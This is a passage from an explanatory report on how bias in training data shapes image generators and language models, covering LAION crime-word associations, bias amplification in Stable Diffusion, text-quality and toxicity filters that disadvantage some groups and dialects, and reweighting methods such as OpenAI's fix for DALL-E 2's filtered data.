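| East Asian | −22% |

Middle Eastern people therefore appear with crime words about three times as often as their overall share would predict. The collection has 42 men for every 35 women, so men's share starts at about 55%, and a relative increase of 57% would raise it to about 86%. A small group can have a large relative change even when its share moves by only a few percentage points. If White people made up 60% of the labelled total, a 22% fall would take them to 47%, while a group that tripled from 3% would reach only 9%.

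These figures measure how often a group appears near a crime word, not how often a caption calls someone a criminal. The count also includes a lawyer in a story about a prosecution or a police officer making an arrest. The word list contains "battery", so a man replacing his phone battery could count too. The figures can't separate prejudice in the captions from patterns in news coverage or in crime itself.

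The team also scored the captions with a program that rates text as positive or negative based on its words. Among captions that weren't neutral, 33% were negative for images of men, 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people. However, a hate-speech detector gave higher scores to captions of images showing women, partly because it flagged a lot of sexual content.

The team also looked for themes in descriptions that a model had written for each person. Middle Eastern men were strongly associated with Islam, firearms and the military, Southeast Asian people with markets and food, and White people with general topics such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers. Some of the associations are errors, such as "Java (programming language)" for Southeast Asian people, which came from the name of the Indonesian island. The team couldn't explain why Black women were associated with volcanic eruptions.

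### Predicting a generator's bias from its data

If a generator learns gender bias from its training images, the share of women it draws for each concept should follow the share in the data. Girrbach and colleagues tested this with a list of 3,710 words for people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions containing it, kept the images that show only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They used only words that appear in at least 100 captions.

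They then gave two early versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.1 and 1.4, prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". They generated 100 images per word from each model, or 742,000 in total. They counted only images with exactly one person of clear gender, and tried up to 500 times per word to get 100 of them. For each word, they paired the share of women in the data with the share in the generated images, then fitted a straight line through the resulting points.

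The fit gave an R² of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. R² compares the errors of two ways of guessing how many women the generator will draw for a word:

R² = 1 − (squared errors when guessing from the line) / (squared errors when always guessing the average)

An R² of 1 means every point lies on the line, and 0 means the line is no better than guessing the average. An R² of 0.64 means that knowing the share of women in the training images removes 64% of the squared error left by guessing the average. The team found a similar relationship for CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, with an R² between 0.57 and 0.71 depending on which pictures they used to measure the models' bias.

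*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* summarises these results as showing that co-occurrence in the data can linearly predict 60–70% of gender bias. This percentage is an R², which measures how well the data predicts differences between concepts. It doesn't show that the data causes 60–70% of the bias, or whether the generator draws the right number of women overall. If the share of women in the generator's images were 20 percentage points lower than in the data for every concept, R² would still be 1.

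Stable Diffusion seems to tilt towards men overall. The team found many concepts for which most training images show women but most generated images show men. They think the true relationship is an S-shaped curve, with the generator pushing moderate imbalances towards the extremes, but curved fits improved R² by only one to three points. The linear fit is worse for narrower sets of words. When they tested CLIP on 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, the correlation with the data was positive but low.

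The test was inconclusive for race because too few captions paired the concepts with people who weren't White. So the study shows that LAION-400M links Middle Eastern and Black people to crime words, but not whether Stable Diffusion has learned this link.

### Why prediction doesn't prove cause

A prediction can succeed because something else affects both the data and the generator. Versions 1.1 and 1.4 were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, so the team's counts from LAION-400M are only a stand-in for the training data. The word counts may work as predictors because both collections reflect the same patterns on the web.

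The text encoder, which turns a prompt into an embedding (a list of numbers that guides image generation), is another possible source of bias. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2024) notes that Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's encoder, whose training data isn't public. If "nurse" is already close to "woman" in CLIP's embeddings, the generator could draw mostly female nurses whatever its own training images show.

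In *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) trained a small image generator from scratch on images of nurses, philosophers and people in general, with equal numbers of men and women in each category. Its prompt embeddings were biased, with "nurse" closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". The generator produced mostly female nurses, mostly male philosophers and a roughly even mix of people, so balanced training images do not guarantee balanced output. They also proved that a sufficiently biased embedding must produce unbalanced images, but they acknowledge that the proof requires the embeddings to be extremely close together. The experiment is therefore more informative about real generators than the theorem, even though it covered only three categories.

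The best way to show that training images cause bias is to change them and train again. *CLIP the Bias* (2024) did this with CLIP models and found that balancing the data reduced their tendency to favour one gender, whereas adding more data did little. Balanced data had a large effect even when the models saw it only in the last tenth of training. This is good evidence that the data matters, although CLIP is not an image generator. *Data Matters Most* compares OpenAI's original CLIP with OpenCLIP, a version trained on LAION. Making the model larger reduced gender bias in OpenAI's CLIP but increased it in OpenCLIP, so the effect of size appears to depend on the data.

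### The bias amplification paradox

Training pushes a generator towards the proportions in its data, so it is puzzling when the output is more skewed. This is the paradox in the title of the paper by Seshadri and colleagues. They studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. They used four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images for each occupation and prompt. For comparison, they took a random sample of 500 training images per occupation whose captions included its name. They measured amplification as

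*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* the percentage in the training images. For engineers, *G* was 10 and *T* was 25, so amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average for version 1.4 was 12.57 points.

Much of this gap arose because the captions and the prompts were worded differently. The prompts never mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the captions did. People are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those for men.

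Suppose the training data contains images of 1,000 mechanics, of whom 200 (20%) are women. Removing the images whose captions mention gender leaves 64 women and 560 men, so the share of women falls to about 10%. The prompt "a mechanic" resembles the remaining captions, so a generator that has learned the data perfectly should draw about 10% women in response. Comparing its output with the 20% in the full data would make it appear to amplify bias. For engineers, women made up 10% of both the training images whose captions didn't mention gender and the generated images.

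The training captions and the prompts also differed in other ways. Some training captions with the word "president" were about the presidents of Planned Parenthood, a local business association and an Indian cricket board. When prompted for a president, Stable Diffusion usually drew a head of state, often an American one. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the captions most similar to the prompts. Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts.

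| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions naming the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that don't mention gender | Four short prompts | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | Four short prompts | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions that don't mention gender | Four short prompts | 4.35 points |
| Random captions naming the occupation | The same captions | 0.68 points |
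| Only captions that don't mention gender | The same captions | 2.05 points |

The 0.68-point figure understates the amplification because many of those captions state the person's gender, and the generator followed them 98% of the time. The 2.05 points for captions that don't mention gender is a fairer estimate. Differences in wording explain 84% of the apparent amplification by that estimate, or 65% if we use the 4.35 points for similar captions.

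Seshadri and colleagues' measure excludes occupations where the skew changed direction, such as a job in which most training images show women but most generated images show men. Girrbach's team often found such reversals, which are arguably the worst errors a generator can make.

The explanation doesn't help users either, since they mostly write short prompts. Someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only one time in ten. Small changes in wording can have large effects. Women made up 9.4% of the images for "A portrait photo of an attorney" but 65.1% for "A photo of an attorney at work".

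The same problem affects the prediction test, because Girrbach's team counted all captions containing a concept, including those that mention gender. If captions point out female sailors, as they do female mechanics, the team's figure for the share of women among sailors in the data is probably too high. Counting only captions without gender terms might improve the fit.

### How generator settings change the bias

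Some of the remaining amplification may come from guidance, a setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more closely. At each step, the generator estimates how to remove noise with the prompt and without it, then exaggerates the difference. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, describe the intended result as

*p*<sub>*w*</sub>(image | prompt) ∝ *p*(image) × *p*(prompt | image)<sup>*w*</sup>

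where *w* is the strength of guidance. At *w* = 1, the generator should reproduce its data. A higher value favours images that are especially typical of the prompt, and if most engineers in the data are men, a male engineer is more typical.

Suppose men and women are equally common in the data overall, 75% of the engineers are men, and gender is the only thing that distinguishes pictures of engineers from other pictures. The formula then gives 75% men at *w* = 1, 90% at *w* = 2 and 96% at *w* = 3. Real pictures differ in many other ways, so the formula won't give the exact share for a real generator. But Kim and colleagues found that gender bias also grew with guidance in FLUX.2, a much newer generator than those in the LAION studies. They divide a generator's total bias into the part it has without extra guidance and the part guidance adds.

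Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) found in *How I Met Your Bias* that settings can also reduce bias. They trained generators on datasets with a known bias, including one of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The output was less biased than the data with weak guidance and few steps of noise removal, and more biased with strong guidance. When only the number of steps changed, the share of men among the lawyers generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. Roos and colleagues suspect that using few steps introduces errors that make some images differ from the typical result.

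*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) found only small differences between the training data and the output of generators that don't use text prompts. This fits the idea that prompts and guidance produce much of the amplification. But the study used only two datasets, one of celebrity faces and one of fashion photographs, and according to the paper, the result may not apply elsewhere.

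### Newer models and the real workforce

Many studies compare generated images with employment statistics instead of training data. This shows how closely a generator's images match society, but not whether the generator has amplified the bias in its training data. Women make up 16% of American engineers, 25% of those in the LAION sample and 10% of those in Stable Diffusion's images, so the generated share is 6 percentage points below the workforce and 15 below the training data.

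Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four generations of Stable Diffusion with US employment figures for 20 occupations. They generated 2,000 images with each model and used an automatic classifier to label gender and race.

| Model | Men | Average shortfall of women compared with the workforce | People labelled White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 56.7% |
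| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 57.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 60.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 62.0% |

Some of these shortfalls, which Gupta and Brown call "bias amplification", reverse the gender imbalance in the workforce. Women make up 82% of American social workers, but only 22% of those drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1. A generator that exaggerated the imbalance would have drawn more than 82% women. Across ten occupations that women have historically dominated, 57.6% of the images showed men, which matches the bias towards men that Girrbach's team found in earlier versions.

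Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was the least skewed towards men, but it was the most sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and 98% of the pilots it generated were men, up from 80–88% in the earlier models. It also produced the highest proportion of White people. The figures for race are less certain than those for gender, because Gupta and Brown manually checked the classifier only for gender, and on only 50 images.

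## What do location, income and identity reveal about text chosen for language models?

Developers of language models discard most of the web's text before training, using data filters, which are rules or classifiers that decide which documents enter the training set. A filter usually receives only the words on a page, so its records include how many pages it removed but not who wrote them. Any bias against a group therefore stays hidden until someone links each page to its author's location or identity.

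Some researchers study text written by members of a group, such as a transgender woman's blog about gardening, while others study text about a group, such as a newspaper column about transgender people, whoever wrote it. If a filter removes the blog, the model learns less from transgender writers. If it removes the column, the training data may lose either useful information about transgender people or insulting claims about them.

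### How a filter decides

The simplest kind of filter is a block list, such as the one used to build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which Google used to train its T5 language model. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) explain in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that C4's developers started with one month's pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They removed very short pages and pages that a program gave less than a 99% probability of being in English. They also removed every page containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those words.

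The list includes slurs but also the word "sex", and a single match removes a page. This filter removed 30 million of the remaining 395 million pages. Those pages held 21% of the text because they were about three times as long as the pages that stayed. Longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word.

OpenAI used a different kind of filter for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The developers chose reference texts that they considered good, including Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They then trained a classifier to distinguish these texts from random Common Crawl pages. It gives each page a score:

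P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)</sup>)

Each *x* measures how often a word or short phrase appears on the page, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Words typical of the reference texts get positive weights, and words typical of random web pages get negative ones. The score therefore measures how closely a page's wording resembles that of the reference texts, not whether the page is accurate or well written. According to Dodge and colleagues, applying this filter and removing duplicates cut GPT-3's Common Crawl data from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes.

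### Scores for school newspapers

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested whose writing such a filter scores highly. They rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description, using 240 million words each of reference text and Common Crawl text. The filter distinguished the two sources with 91.7% accuracy on text held back from training.

They then collected articles from US high school newspapers whose websites used the same template. After discarding newspapers with fewer than 100 articles, they had 910,000 articles published from 2010 to 2019 at 1,410 schools across every state. School newspapers suit this test because they are all the same sort of publication and each has a known address. They used ZIP codes and counties to match the schools with census data, and measured wealth by the median home value in the ZIP code, not by income.

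For each school, they averaged the scores of its articles. They then fitted a regression, which estimates how much the average changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same. It covered the 968 schools with suitable data. Its main terms were

score = 0.076 − 0.069*R* + 0.059*E* + 0.010 log₂*H* + 0.006 log₂*S* + …

*R* is the rural share of the county's population, *E* is the share of adults in the ZIP code with a bachelor's degree, *H* is the median home value and *S* is the number of students. The other terms cover the type of school and the ratio of students to teachers. Each doubling of home values adds 0.010 to the score, or one point on a scale from 0 to 100. A rise of 17 percentage points in the share of graduates or a fall of 14 percentage points in the rural share has the same effect.

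Each effect is small, but they add up. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county, in an area where 70% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. An otherwise similar school is in an entirely rural county, in an area where the figures are 20% and $100,000. The regression puts the urban school about 13 points higher. Even so, it explains only 14% of the variation between schools' newspapers.

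The evidence for an effect of wealth is the weakest. When Gururangan's team added each school's racial make-up to the regression, home values no longer had a statistically significant effect. The shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect either. When the team instead added the local Republican vote in 2016, both home values and the rural share lost significance. Education and school size remained significant in both cases. These characteristics overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate in a regression, but the evidence is stronger for education than for wealth.

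Subject matters far more than any of these characteristics. Among 10,000 opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on average than those about food, and those about sports games scored 25 points higher. Articles containing words like "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. The school regression doesn't account for subject, so students in educated areas may score higher partly because they write more about national politics.

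The scores also failed to match other measures of quality. Among about 17,600 news articles, those from unreliable outlets scored no lower than those from reliable ones. One piece of COVID disinformation, about Germany starving unvaccinated people, scored 0.93. In 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the examiners' marks correlated only weakly with the filter's scores (0.12). The essay question mattered much more, with essays about whether advertisements exaggerate averaging 0.74 and essays about travelling with a tour guide averaging 0.05. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and drama scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and lower than a collection of fan fiction.

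Gururangan and colleagues didn't train a language model on the filtered text, so they measured whose writing would be filtered out but not how this would change a model's output. The schools they studied weren't a random sample, and a school's neighbourhood is weak evidence about any one student's family.

### How filters have changed

Developers now often use a large language model to define quality. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, describe the usual procedure. The large model gives a sample of pages an "educational" score, typically from 0 to 5. Developers then train a much smaller classifier to imitate the scores, because running the large model on the whole web would cost too much. FineWeb-Edu, a well-known collection made this way, keeps pages that score at least 3. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), that leaves 1.3 trillion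 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 15 trillion.

These classifiers no longer compare pages directly with Wikipedia, but pages that resemble it still tend to score higher. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information unchanged. All three classifiers tested gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. Scores also varied by subject, with science among the highest.

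Their experiment didn't examine who wrote the pages, so it doesn't show whether newer filters still give higher scores to text from educated or urban areas. A 2026 survey, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, still cites the school newspaper study for the claim that filters favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. That claim is well supported only for filters that use reference texts like GPT-3's, and even for those filters the evidence on wealth is weak.

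### What website owners write about themselves

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used a more direct source than a school's address, which describes a neighbourhood. They found "about me" and "about us" pages, where website owners describe themselves, on 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl, and paired each one with another page from the same site. Software extracted the owner's interests, occupation and country where the page mentioned them. In a manual check, the country was correct for 91% of the websites. They left out race and gender because people seldom state them on these pages, but they cite a study in which an image filter removed more data from older women, younger men and LGBTQ+ people.

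The team tested six quality filters and four programs that detect English. For most of them, the team simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and, separately, keeping only the highest-scoring 10%. If a filter treated all occupations alike, each would lose 10% of its pages in the first simulation and keep 10% in the second. But when the team removed the pages that scored lowest on a rebuilt GPT-3 filter, home inspectors lost 33% of their pages and estate agents lost 23%. When the team kept only the highest-scoring pages, news correspondents kept 38% of theirs and game developers kept 37%.

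These results probably reflect the reference texts, which contain a lot of news and few descriptions of houses. The quality classifiers also gave lower scores to occupations with lower prestige, but the relationship was small. Organisations lost slightly more pages than individuals did, although the team had expected organisations' more professional writing to score higher. A website's subject generally affected its quality score more than its owner's location did, which fits the results for the school newspapers.

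Location mattered most for the programs that detect English. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a website associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some affected pages included a translation or another language alongside the English, and others contained local names that the program didn't recognise as English. After the team accounted for subject and length, Asian websites still received the lowest scores from all four programs. The true effect may be larger, because the team had already excluded pages that one of the programs scored as unlikely to be English. The team found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product, so language seems to explain Asia's low scores better than national wealth does.

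English-language collections are geographically uneven for other reasons too. Dodge and colleagues looked up where 175,000 pages in C4 were hosted. Slightly more than half were hosted in the United States, and India hosted only 3.4% as many. But hosting is a weak clue to where an author lives, because an Indian newspaper can rent a server in Virginia. Filters for other languages raise a similar problem. *propella-1* (2026) compares web text in six European languages and warns that a single quality threshold may be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

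### Dialect as a clue to the author

Most web pages don't describe their author. Dodge and colleagues considered it impractical and ethically questionable to guess each author's identity, so they used dialect as a stand-in. They ran a program trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with census data on race. It estimates how likely a page is to be in African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or another variety.

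Dodge and colleagues then compared C4 with a version made without the block list. The list had removed 42% of the pages that the program labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned. African American English made up 0.07% of the pages that remained. Removal rates may differ partly because the list includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed, and the filter can't distinguish who is using it.

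The dialect labels were poor. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check pages from C4 that the program had assigned to their dialect. The annotators found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the pages to which the program gave a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave a probability above 90%. Many of the wrongly labelled pages were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The annotators also thought a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of the C4 pages in which they did recognise the dialect. Some of those were posts by companies imitating it.

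The 42% figure therefore covers a mixture of genuine writing, song lyrics, advertising and spam, so the true removal rate for Black authors could be higher or lower.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White mainstream English. But they chose the test pages with the same dialect program, at probabilities of at least 80%, where its labels had been least reliable in C4. Their counts for FineWeb also depend on the program's labels. It labelled about 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb as African American English, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which developers made by applying the educational classifier to FineWeb. The classifier seems to have reduced the share about thirtyfold, though part of the reduction may have come from removing lyrics and spam.

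In another test, the team used texts from known sources, including transcripts of conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Most of the filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the tweets or lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that developers' choice of sources may affect the dialect's share more than their filters do.

### Text about a group

Text about a group is easier to measure, because a search can find the words that name the group. Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 kinds of identity terms and found that C4's block list was most likely to remove pages mentioning sexual orientation. In a manual check of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and some of these were about same-sex marriage. Most of the checked pages were the kind of content that C4's developers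 wanted to exclude, but the list also removed a good deal of ordinary discussion.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to four filters and three guardrails. A guardrail is a model that checks users' requests and a chatbot's answers for harmful content. The researchers searched 102,727 Common Crawl pages for sentences that mentioned a gender, a region of the world, or a named person whose details were in Wikidata, a public database. They ran all seven systems on these sentences. Shutterstock is the block list used for C4, and Hatebase is a list of slurs.

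| System | Type | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | Filter | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | Filter | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma | Filter | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | Filter | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-Guard | Guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
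| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The percentages show how often the system flagged sentences mentioning each group. Shutterstock and all three guardrails flagged transgender people more often than cisgender people, and women more often than men. The other filters showed little difference, or a small one in the opposite direction, so the paper's claim that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups is too broad.

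Stranisci and colleagues calculated the rates in the table from sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the table doesn't show that the block list would remove three quarters of all web sentences about transgender people. If that is true of every column, the four filters' rates for each group should add up to at least 100%. They add up to 101% for transgender people but only 77% for cisgender people. The two groups' rates may be percentages of different sets of sentences, so the gap between them is uncertain.

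A companion study, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026), gives a better idea of the overall rates because it sampled the same Common Crawl release without first selecting flagged sentences. It identified named people using Wikidata. The Shutterstock list removed 2.3% of mentions of Western men and 4.2% of mentions of Western women, compared with 1.6% and 3.0% for men and women from post-colonial backgrounds. The list still removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men, but it left at least 95% of mentions of every group.

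Pornography explains some of this difference. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Quality filters instead removed more mentions of men. One that used OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women. Combining this filter with the block list could therefore leave a larger share of women than in the original data.

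The larger audit also found extreme results for some regions. The block list flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central America, and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9%. Rates this high may mean that many of the sentences came from similar pages, such as adult advertisements, so the rates are weak evidence of how the systems treat Central Americans in general.

To test whether people would agree with the systems, Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students decide whether to remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by filters and 91.3% of those flagged by guardrails. For example, they would have kept a sentence about a Black singer's aggressive 1970s songs about sex, which automated systems had flagged. They also wanted to remove some advertisements for sexual services that every filter had passed.

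These percentages are not false-alarm rates for the web as a whole, because the researchers chose extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, and those are likely to include more borderline cases. Two students also can't represent the range of views about offensive language, and they agreed only moderately with each other (kappa = 0.46).

Both studies measure which groups a text mentions, which doesn't show who wrote it. A sentence about transgender people might come from a transgender writer, a doctor or someone who hates transgender people. Neither study trained a model on the filtered text, so they don't show whether removing these sentences would make a model more or less biased.

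Outsiders can't run such tests on most leading models because they don't know which filters the developers used. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less willing to publish their filters. The report on Google's Gemma, for example, gives only a brief, general description of rules and classifiers for removing harmful or low-quality content.

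## How can training data be reweighted to reduce bias?

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts in the loss, whereas filtering either keeps an example or discards it. If a photograph of a female engineer has a weight of 2, the model's errors on it count double, as if the photograph appeared twice. With suitable weights, a developer can remove the correlation between a group and an occupation in the training data without changing any pictures or captions.

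### Calculating the weights

The usual rule gives each example the weight

*w* = P(group) × P(concept) / P(group, concept)

Each training example can be weighted by the share of the data that would combine its group and concept if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually does. A combination that is rarer than expected gets a weight above 1. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, set out this rule for classifiers that learn from biased records, such as past hiring decisions. It also suits generative models, because their training loss is a sum over many examples, each of which can be weighted.

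Suppose a collection has 100 images of engineers, 80 of them men, and 100 images of other people, 40 of them men. Men appear in 60% of the images and engineers in 50%. If gender and occupation were unrelated, male engineers would make up 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the collection. They make up 40%, so their weight is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

| Images | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male engineers | 80 | 0.75 | 60 |
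| Female engineers | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Other men | 40 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Other women | 60 | 0.67 | 40 |

If *p* is the probability that the generator draws an engineer as a man, the weighted loss is

−60 log *p* − 40 log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest at *p* = 0.6. Without the weights it would be smallest at 0.8.

Engineers and other people are now both 60% men, so the association bias is gone. The representation bias remains, because men still make up 60% of the whole collection. The rule keeps that share fixed, so raising women's share among engineers lowers it in the other images, in this example from 60% to 40%.

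This side effect can do harm in medicine. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated 3,000 datasets in which classifiers had to identify people with an outcome such as an illness. Reweighting made the rates of missed cases in two groups more similar. But when the outcome was more common in a minority group, the classifiers missed 6 percentage points more of that group's cases, or about 82 more per 10,000 members. About three quarters of the apparent improvement in similarity came from doing worse on the minority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy wouldn't have noticed. Similarly, a developer who counts women only among the engineers a generator draws could miss a fall in the number of women in its other images.

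To remove the representation bias as well, the developer can replace P(group) in the formula with a target share. With a target of 50% men, the weights in the table become 0.625, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.83, and both sets of images become half men. *FairBalance* (2021) includes a simpler formula for classifiers, which divides 1 by the number of examples with the same group and label. This makes all four combinations of group and label equally common, and in the example the weights have the same proportions as those above. But if engineers made up only 1% of a collection, this formula would raise their share to 50%, which would be an odd mix for training an image generator.

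### Where the rule goes wrong

Errors in the attribute labels weaken the correction. Suppose a classifier labels gender correctly for 90% of the men and 90% of the women in the example, and the developer calculates the weights from these labels. After weighting, the proportion of people labeled as men is the same among engineers as among other people, but the true proportions are about 69% and 53%. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to about 17, but anyone who checks it with the same labels will find no gap.

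Very rare combinations get very large weights. If only one of the 100 engineers were a woman, her picture would have a weight of 30.5. The generator would then learn what female engineers look like from one photograph, and might copy it. OpenAI found in 2022 that its image generators sometimes reproduced training pictures, and that these pictures all had many near-duplicates in the data. A large weight has much the same effect as duplication. Reweighting also cannot add female engineers to a collection that has none.

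The rule also removes associations that reflect real differences. Ionescu and colleagues point out that breast cancer is far more common in women. Applying the rule to pictures of breast cancer patients would raise the share of men in those pictures to match their share of the whole collection. The formula can't determine which associations to remove, so someone has to decide.

### Weighting images without labelling people

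Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, found a way to calculate weights without labelling the people in the training images. The developer needs a second, smaller collection with roughly the proportions that the generator should produce. A classifier then learns to predict which of the two collections an image came from. If it gives an image from the large collection a probability *c* of belonging to the small reference collection, the weight is

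*w* = γ × *c* / (1 − *c*)

Here γ corrects for any difference between the numbers of images from each collection in the classifier's training data. If the numbers are equal, γ is 1.

Suppose women make up 90% of the large collection and 50% of the reference collection. Pictures of men are then five times as common in the reference collection, so their ideal weight is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The ideal weight for pictures of women is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. The classifier can approximate these weights without gender labels because the two collections differ mainly in their gender balance.

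Choi and colleagues tested reweighting on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They trained a generator on a biased set, in which 90% of the faces were women, and a balanced reference set. With the weights, a gender classifier labelled 52 of 100 generated faces as women, compared with 67 of 100 without them. These samples are small and somewhat overstate the method's benefit. In larger tests, with reference sets ranging from a tenth of the biased set's size to the same size, the weights reduced the measured imbalance by 49.3% on average, but image quality fell slightly. Training on the reference set alone didn't produce recognisable faces.

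The method still needs labels at an earlier stage, when the balanced reference set is built. Choi and colleagues used CelebA's gender labels for this, and a developer without such labels would have to find a collection that someone else had carefully balanced. Choi and colleagues also warn that generated faces of an underrepresented group may become less varied, because the generator learns them from relatively few pictures.

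The estimated weights can also be inaccurate. Kim, Na and colleagues (2024) explain in *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* that the classifier tends to be overconfident, especially when the reference set is small or very different from the main one. If it gives a picture a probability of 0.99 when the correct value is 0.9, the weight will be 99 instead of 9.

Their remedy relies on how most image generators learn, which is by removing noise from pictures. Noise makes the two collections look more alike, so the classifier makes smaller errors on noisy pictures. They therefore calculate a separate weight for each noise level and add a correction that steers the generator away from what is typical of the biased set. In a simple two-dimensional test, the total error in the weights across all noise levels was 39.1% of the error with one fixed weight per example. The method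 also beat fixed weights on four image collections, including CelebA.

### How OpenAI repaired a filter for DALL-E 2

OpenAI used the idea from Choi and colleagues for DALL-E 2, the image generator it released in 2022. It trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, after using classifiers to remove violent and sexual ones. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all such images, even if that meant removing many harmless ones. The classifiers removed about 5% of the data, most of which did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

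To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more images of men than of women, while the filtered version generated almost only images of men. To explain this, OpenAI suggested that pictures of women on the web may be sexualised more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased against women.

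OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined total. That change seems too small to explain what happened to the chief executives. Perhaps the filters removed pictures of women in business at a higher rate, or the generator amplified a small change in its data.

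OpenAI illustrates reweighting with an example about cats and dogs. Suppose half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cat pictures and 75% of the dog pictures. Two thirds of the remaining pictures now show cats. Counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the balance.

To find such weights automatically, OpenAI trained a classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered data, and had it estimate which set each image came from. The weight was

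*w* = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the example with cats and dogs, an ideal classifier would give each dog a probability of 0.6 and each cat about 0.43. Their weights would be 1.5 and 0.75, so each dog would count twice as much as each cat.

OpenAI built this simple classifier on a small version of CLIP and deliberately kept it weak. A stronger one might have learned exactly which images the filters remove, and would then have been useless for finding the broad types of image that had become too rare.

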